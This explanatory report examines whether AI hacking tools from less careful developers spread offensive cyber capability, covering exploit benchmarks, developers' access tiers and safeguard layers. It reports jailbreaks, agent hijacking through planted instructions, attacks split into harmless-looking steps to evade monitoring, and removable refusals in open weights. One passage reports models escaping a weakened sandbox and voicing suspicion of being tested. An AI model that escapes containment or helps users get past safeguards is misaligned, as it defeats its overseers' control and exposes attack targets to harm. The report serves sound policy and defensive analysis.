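# Whether AI cybersecurity tools from less careful developers could spread dangerous offensive capability

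## Why do other developers' choices matter when one limits a model that can hack?

General-purpose AI models, which write text and code on request, have become good at computer security work. The strongest can find flaws in widely used software, write code that exploits them, and complete an attack on a simulated company network without human help. A model that can do any of these things is a cyber-capable model. Some developers give their strongest models only to vetted users, while others publish models for anyone to download, or sell products built on them, with fewer checks. An attacker needs only one supplier, so one developer's caution may achieve little if another offers a comparable model.

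### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Most flaws do nothing until someone works out an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to produce an effect the attacker wants. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates the two skills an attack needs. Discovery means finding a flaw, for instance by reading through a program for lines that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means using a known flaw to cause a crash or to run any code the attacker chooses.

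A patch is a fix that the software's maker publishes. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. The name refers to the time the maker has had to fix the flaw, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*. An N-day is a vulnerability with a patch that many users have not installed. The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation.

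In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic call N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. Turning that comparison into an exploit used to take scarce specialists a long time, and the delay protected users who patched late. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues gave 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. It built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour.

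Nobody has found a clean way to separate the skill of fixing software flaws from the skill of exploiting them. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, not from an effort to train it as a hacker, and the same progress made it better at patching. Building exploits can also help defenders, because software maintainers receive many reports of supposed flaws and a working exploit proves that a report is real. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel and Daniel Stenberg of curl, a heavily audited code library, had both complained of worthless AI-written reports. By spring 2026, both were saying that many of the reports had become good, in statements quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to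 security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks, are a precedent for tools that help both attackers and defenders. They raised fears that attackers would find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues write that fuzzers did help attackers but are now a standard part of defence. They expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, but are less sure about the short term, when they think the outcome depends on how carefully the leading laboratories release their models.

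### From reading code to moving through a network

Carlini and colleagues used a very simple setup to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a harness (software that supplies a model with tools, memory and a procedure) and asked it in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to test it, and repeats this until it either reports a flaw with a demonstration or reports that it found none. Much of the search relies on repetition: about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

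Exploit development comes next, followed by the stage that most resembles a break-in. An intruder who controls one machine explores the network, steals passwords or other credentials, and uses them to reach more machines until he gets the data or administrator privileges he wants. Each step may be easy, but earlier models could not keep track of dozens of them over many hours, with dead ends along the way.

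### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for that model on puzzles at this level. Such puzzles test skills one at a time, and the best models now score close to the maximum on many of them, so comparisons between developers rely on harder tests.

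ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building an exploit. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, collected 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome, and left its usual defences switched on. The model receives the flawed version, a short description and the patch, which makes this an N-day test. It then has 300 turns, each a round of thinking and one use of a tool. The score counts 16 separate achievements on a ladder with five tiers:

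- running the flawed lines at all
- triggering the flaw, for instance with a crash that the patched version does not suffer
- gaining control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a wall around the data of web pages
- gaining control of memory beyond that wall
- taking over what the program executes, up to running the attacker's own code

Automatic checks decide each point, so neither a human nor another model has to judge.

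ExploitBench tested nine models in the spring of 2026. All nine reached the flawed code in nearly every case. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running its own code, on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight models on general release, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached that level, on one flaw and only inside OpenAI's own harness. Lee and Brumley read the gap as an indication of what public models will be able to do as they catch up. They also warn against treating the score as a rate of successful attacks, since the test doesn't require an exploit to evade security software or to work when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact version. ExploitBench also doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, because the model is given the flaw at the start.

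"The Last Ones" tests how well a model can move through a network. It is a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can safely run attacks, and AISI modeled it on a corporate network. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, puts its size at about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and take data from it (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

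The range is easier to attack than most real targets because it has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also planted a route to the goal. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in.

AISI has since built harder ranges, and "The Last Ones" no longer marks the limit of what models can do. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had again switched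 off the models' safeguards and included no human defenders, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as still calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The older range remains useful for comparing the leading developers with those behind them.

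### Who supplies the capability

Closed laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on computers they control and give users access through a service. This lets them apply safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring accounts, banning users and checking identities. They can also choose who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme.

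Open-weight developers, such as Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi K3) and Z.ai (which makes GLM-5.3), publish a model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. They can train it to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but afterwards they cannot watch what people do with downloaded copies, ban anyone from using them or take them back.

Firms and individual programmers who make security tools typically build on models that others trained, adding a harness and expertise in a particular kind of work. Anthropic gave XBOW, a security company, access to Mythos Preview. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased as Mythos Preview's discoveries. If AISLE is right, part of the capability, at least for discovery, was already available to anyone with a good enough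 procedure.

### The argument from the least careful supplier

The worry about less careful developers comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Attackers can choose their supplier.
2. Suppliers differ in the care they take to prevent misuse.
3. A less careful supplier's tool is capable enough for what the attackers want to do.
4. That capability is what the attackers lack.

If all four premises are true, a careful developer's restrictions mostly send attackers to other suppliers, and the danger to everyone depends on the least careful supplier with a capable model. The conclusion needs every premise. Attackers gain nothing from a lax supplier if they cannot get its model or cannot afford to run it. If all suppliers were equally careful, attackers would have no reason to switch. A lax supplier with a weak model does little harm until the model improves. And if attackers already have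 the skill, or if something else holds them back, the marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what attackers could already do with other tools) is small.

Attackers can choose between developers' tools, though they do not always choose the least careful developer. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that in 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. They evidently preferred a good tool with safeguards to a worse one without them.

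Whether a tool is "capable enough" depends on the target. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. It finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, but it never reached the highest level of ExploitBench, which the strongest models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws. These results suggest that a model from a less careful developer was already of some use against a small, undefended network but fell well short against Chrome.

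Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, predicted that hacking capabilities like this model's would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, expected models of that level to be widely available within six to twelve months, so between November 2026 and May 2027. Just Security argued that restricting a release therefore "only buys time", and that safeguards work as a strategy only if every sufficiently capable model has them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in being known for dangerously powerful models, and Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was warranted. Even if such models do become widely available, attackers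 may not have been short of this capability to begin with.

The evidence on that last point conflicts. Xiao and colleagues say that the scarcity of experts held back exploit development more than any other step of an N-day attack, and Anthropic engineers with no security training have asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that installing and running an AI agent still daunts some non-technical users but is rapidly getting easier. However, an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and a better exploit builder does not automatically help with these steps. Security experts interviewed by Johnson (2026) in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* hold that established security controls can largely contain the threat. Just Security notes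 that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities. If they left the rest alone because exploits were hard to build, making exploits easier to build changes a great deal, but they may already have had all the ways in that they needed.

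## Who can use each developer's most capable hacking models?

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their strongest hacking models from the general public, but they initially differed on who should have access. In April 2026 Anthropic chose about 50 organisations. A week later OpenAI said it would expand its programme to thousands of people who could prove their identity. By November the two companies' rules had become more similar, and each had a fairly open tier for defensive work and a much narrower one for work that resembles an attack.

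### Project Glasswing's first members

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a rival AI developer. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and could also use the model for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

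Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It wanted to release models of similar strength eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, members could fix flaws before attackers got a comparable model.

A small group can protect many people if it maintains software that many people use. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the fix benefits, even if they don't have access to Mythos Preview. This doesn't work for a badly configured hospital network or a program that a water company wrote for itself, because nobody else is likely to look for those flaws. The partners that Anthropic named in April included no hospitals or water companies.

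On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

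### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to Opus. Most Fable users were therefore using a model about as strong as the one Anthropic had withheld two months earlier, as long as they avoided the blocked subjects.

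To misuse Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get into a member's account or systems. Now anyone with a Fable account has access to the model, and the only safeguards against that person using it for hacking are the classifiers and Anthropic's monitoring.

On 12 June Anthropic suspended both versions to comply with a US government export-control directive. By 21 August it was offering Mythos 5 again and had added a less direct form of access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct a model directly. A customer who receives only suggested patches can't ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore let business customers use Mythos 5 without prompting it themselves, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a description of each flaw with a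 proposed fix.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a scheme that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The merged Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

Defense Access is the easiest to get. Individuals and organisations can apply on any paid plan. Independent researchers show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a two-day target for decisions. Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, independent researchers with an ordinary subscription could apply to use its successor.

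Such a user can do a much narrower range of work with it, though. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, investigating incidents and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic measured the difference between tiers with CyScenarioBench, which tests how well a model can plan and carry out attacks in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Without any verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

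These are Anthropic's own figures for Opus, and Mythos might do better or worse. The same model went from no successes to a 68% success rate across tiers that differed only in what the safeguards let through. The four successes under Defense Access also matter, because this tier has the lightest checks. A patient impostor could still get some attacks past a filter that stops 92% of simulated ones, although Anthropic could notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

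Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and Anthropic wants evidence that they already do this work. An in-house team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and also needs professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Applicants must also attest to security measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices.

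Specialized Access is for organisations with permission to test systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops responding) and physical damage.

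Approval in any tier covers only an organisation's own systems and independent research. A firm must apply again for each service or product in which it wants to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for turning an organisation away, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Another reason was that the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, in which case Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach".

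### OpenAI's route from identity checks to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. *Trusted access for cyber* says that OpenAI expected many providers to offer cyber-capable models soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted its own models to strengthen defence from the start. On 14 April, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

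The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra security training and fewer refusals. It can, for instance, analyse a compiled program for flaws without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI reserved the model for the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The rest of the programme's thousands of verified users got existing models with fewer interruptions.

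On 10 August OpenAI set out two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's service normally screens requests before the model answers, and the model is also trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, switches off the screening for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps the trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

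OpenAI collected requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Red. Blue therefore made almost no difference on these requests.

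The specialised model is not always more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench within the usual turn limit, though GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, another test of exploit building. Red customers mainly get a model that will do the work they request.

Individuals can apply for both of OpenAI's tiers, but not for Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires them to sign legal statements about that use. Since 1 September, they have also had to log in with a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone is no longer enough to get into their accounts.

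OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and offers it only to a smaller group of selected Red customers. It rates the model "Critical" for hacking ability, a step above the "High" it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote exploits, while the general model GPT-6 Astra refused all of them under Daybreak Blue. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that customers face additional identity and account checks, and that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

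| Developer | Model and tier | Date (2026) | Who gets in | What the developer checks | What it still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more in June | Anthropic selects the members | All use from outside the programme |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 9 June | The public | No security vetting | Exploit building and other attack tasks; Opus 4.8 answers instead |
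| Anthropic | Mythos, Defense Access | 6 October | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity, description of the work, account security | Most multi-stage attacks |
| Anthropic | Mythos, Red Team Access | 6 October | Organisations with testing teams, up to 75 users | Proof of earlier testing work, background checks, company devices | Ransomware, tests of high-risk safety systems |
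| Anthropic | Mythos, Specialized Access | 6 October | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users | Joint review with the US government | Extortion, mass destruction, physical damage |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, Trusted Access | 14 April | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers | Identity, further proof of defensive work | Fewer requests than standard GPT-5.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 10 August | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, legal statements | 98% of advanced requests in OpenAI's test |
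| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 10 August | Approved individuals and organisations | As for Blue, plus separate approval | 5% of the same requests |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 5 November | Selected Red customers | Additional identity and account checks | Work outside the authorised scope |

Google has also been cautious, releasing its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in a limited pilot. Chinese open-weight developers such as Moonshot AI cannot restrict access this way once they have published a model's weights, although Z.ai did release GLM-5.3 in stages.

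### Who should choose the defenders?

OpenAI said in its April post that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads like an answer to Glasswing, although the post doesn't mention Anthropic. OpenAI wanted to use clear and objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time so that access would depend less on decisions by its staff.

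The case for Anthropic's small group is that, if attackers would soon get comparable models anyway, the people who maintain the most widely used software could make the best use of the months before then. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Because the group had only 50 members, Anthropic could also talk to each one, and it would have noticed fairly quickly if any had started attacking others.

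Restricting access hurt the organizations that were left out. A regional hospital, for example, had no part in the selection and no obvious way to influence it. It also had to install fixes for the vulnerabilities that members found before attackers could use those fixes to build N-day exploits. How much the exclusion hurt is hard to say. Most attackers didn't have a model like Mythos Preview in April either, so an excluded defender was no worse off against them than before. The exclusion becomes harder to justify as comparable models spread, and by October Anthropic had largely dropped it for defensive work.

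OpenAI's approach has the opposite weakness, because an identity check establishes who someone is but reveals little about what they intend to do. It will deter a criminal who fears arrest but do little to stop an intelligence service that can supply an agent with a genuine passport and a registered company. No one at OpenAI can know all of its thousands of users, so monitoring has to catch whatever the checks miss. OpenAI therefore warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available to customers who want it to keep no record of their requests. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, except organisations that already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

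More extensive vetting also takes longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. It has set no target for Specialized Access.

OpenAI never left decisions about access entirely to objective criteria. It picked the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, and it picks which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber. Some of the researchers it was trying to serve still feel left out. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% compliance rate helps explain the complaint, which is strongest for people who need working exploits to prove that a flaw is real and much weaker for teams that mostly read code and install patches.

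OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree less than their April statements suggest. Both let many people use their models for defensive work after a fairly light check, and both hand-pick the users of their least restricted models. But they still treat individuals differently, since an independent researcher can apply for OpenAI's offensive tier but not for Anthropic's, however good their record.

The US government also influences who gets access. It took part in decisions about Glasswing's growth, its June directive cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once, and it helps review each application for Specialized Access. A foreign grid operator that wants to run the riskiest tests on its own systems therefore depends on the US government as well as Anthropic. Anthropic says most operators don't need Specialized Access because Defense Access covers their work.

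Defenders who have permission to use a model must also be able to pay for it. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others with small budgets. Anthropic's fund for open-source security is much smaller, at $35 million in credits.

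### People who never applied

Vetting only covers people who apply. People Anthropic had not approved gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, even though the model had the shortest list of approved users. AI developers and their customers depend on contractors and suppliers, any of which may have an account or machine that can reach the model. Approving more users increases this risk, even if they are all trustworthy.

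Some of the later rules address this problem. Anthropic limits the number of users in its upper tiers, and an organisation that exceeds the limit in the developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it complies. Under Defense Access, the keys that let software connect to the model expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic no longer accepts them at all. These measures, like OpenAI's hardware keys, make stolen credentials less useful. They do little to stop a member's own employee from misusing the model, which is presumably why the upper tiers require background checks.

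A trustworthy user can also lose control of the model, and both companies test for this. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside the authorised scope 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them away from other systems, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder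 to predict.

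## How do safeguards against hacking requests differ between developers?

Identity checks do not limit what a model will do once a user has logged in, so developers that keep their model weights private combine these checks with trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Of these safeguards, a developer can build only trained refusals into published weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

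### What each layer can stop

Trained refusals stop people who openly ask for help with a crime and give up when the model refuses. They work less well for hacking than for many other dangers, because a criminal and a penetration tester may ask for the same exploit. The model can judge a user's purpose only from the conversation, and users can lie. Some also use jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request so that a model answers something it would otherwise refuse.

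Filters, such as the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5, check a request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. They can catch a request that the main model would have accepted, and an output filter can detect an exploit even if the request looked innocent. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can update the filter without retraining the main model.

Monitoring lets a developer examine many requests together. An attacker can divide a break-in into small steps that each look harmless, but the developer may recognise the pattern in an account's activity over a week. By then the attacker may already have got useful help. The developer can ban the account, but this achieves little if the attacker opens another one. Bans work best in combination with identity checks, which make opening a new account harder.

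CAISI distinguishes between model-level safeguards, which are part of the weights, and system-level safeguards, which the developer runs around the model. Filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks are system-level. Trained refusals are model-level, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse them easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a closed laboratory can patch a model after someone defeats its safeguards, but an open-weight developer cannot patch downloaded copies.

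Open-weight developers and other companies that host their models can still apply all five layers to their hosted services. Mistral, a French developer, has released a small classifier called Shieldstral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that runs an open model for its employees might well install such a classifier, but an attacker with a private copy of the model has no reason to.

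Running a private copy of a large model takes powerful hardware. CAISI used data-centre processors to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An attacker without such machines has to rent them or use a copy that someone else hosts, and the host may be monitoring its customers.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both in general and at hacking. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results show how a private copy behaves. Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently.

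CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking requests in two ways. It first sent 30 single-message requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as planning an attack, sabotage and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share of the requests, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail than without the jailbreak.

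CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 and other models ten of ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks and counted how many messages each model completed before it, or a filter around it, stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with an attack if the user avoids openly malicious language. Attackers don't need to state their intentions, so the ExploitBench result better indicates how GLM-5.2 would respond to them.

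The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch report, writes that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. The GLM-5.2 result seems to conflict with the refusals CAISI saw, but it agrees with CAISI's ExploitBench result. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI also set practical tasks and did not state a criminal purpose.

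CAISI called its findings on safeguards and security "mixed" partly because GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models in the comparison, though fewer than the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking helps companies that want to build products on GLM-5.2, but it does little to stop a user who wants the model to attack someone.

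All these results come from an unaltered copy of the model. CAISI did not test a version with the trained refusals removed, and it describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

GLM-5.2 still compares well with the Chinese models CAISI tested the year before. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight developer, with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. In one simulated hijacking, according to TechRepublic, DeepSeek's R1 tried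 to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

The US Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek study as evidence that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was working for a government with an interest in the result. That makes CAISI's praise for parts of GLM-5.2 more credible. GLM-5.2 did much better on malicious requests, and this probably wasn't because the test was easier, since CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks against it. But the two studies cover different companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so they don't show that Chinese developers in general have become more careful.

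### Rankings across nine developers

Safeguards against hacking requests differ widely among Chinese developers and among American ones. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 models from nine developers on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks, some of them about hacking. Models may have seen the published items in training, so the researchers reworded each one in several ways and also placed it in a simulated work setting with pressure to comply. On hacking, where 100 is the safest score, Anthropic scored 73, Z.ai 61, Google 52, Meta 34, DeepSeek 24 and Mistral 10. The gap between the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, was about three times the gap between Z.ai and Anthropic.

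These scores depend on whether the researchers' dashboard averages a model's responses to the different versions of an item or counts only the worst one. Counting only the worst lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. This may be the more relevant measure for hacking, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works. Users can also factor in how capable each model is, which can change the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna graded responses where a benchmark had no fixed answer. They come from two of the three highest-scoring developers, which raises the possibility of favouritism, but they agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

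xAI came second on hacking with 71 points, yet it looks much weaker in a test of how well safeguards resist deliberate attempts to defeat them: Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison by the research group FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating them varied more than a hundredfold between closed models, with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failing most often and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol not failing at all. Care therefore does not divide neatly into closed and open, or American and Chinese.

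Developers' judgements of each other need some caution. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2's successor "without meaningful safeguards", but they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

### Two traps in reading the results

Capability scores often come from tests with some safeguards switched off. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 earned 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38% and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. CAISI tested the three American models without their system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have those safeguards switched on, and Mythos Preview was never open to the public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the form that anyone can download. Although GLM-5.2 scored lowest, the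 public can use all the capability CAISI measured in it, and perhaps very little of what the other three can do.

Testing a model with its safeguards on can understate its ability, because a refused task doesn't show whether the model could have done it. SaferAI's unfinished benchmark is good evidence that Opus 4.7 refuses requests, but not that it is bad at hacking. Anyone who got past its safeguards could use the model's full ability. Estimating the danger from a closed model therefore requires both its score without safeguards and a separate measure of how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

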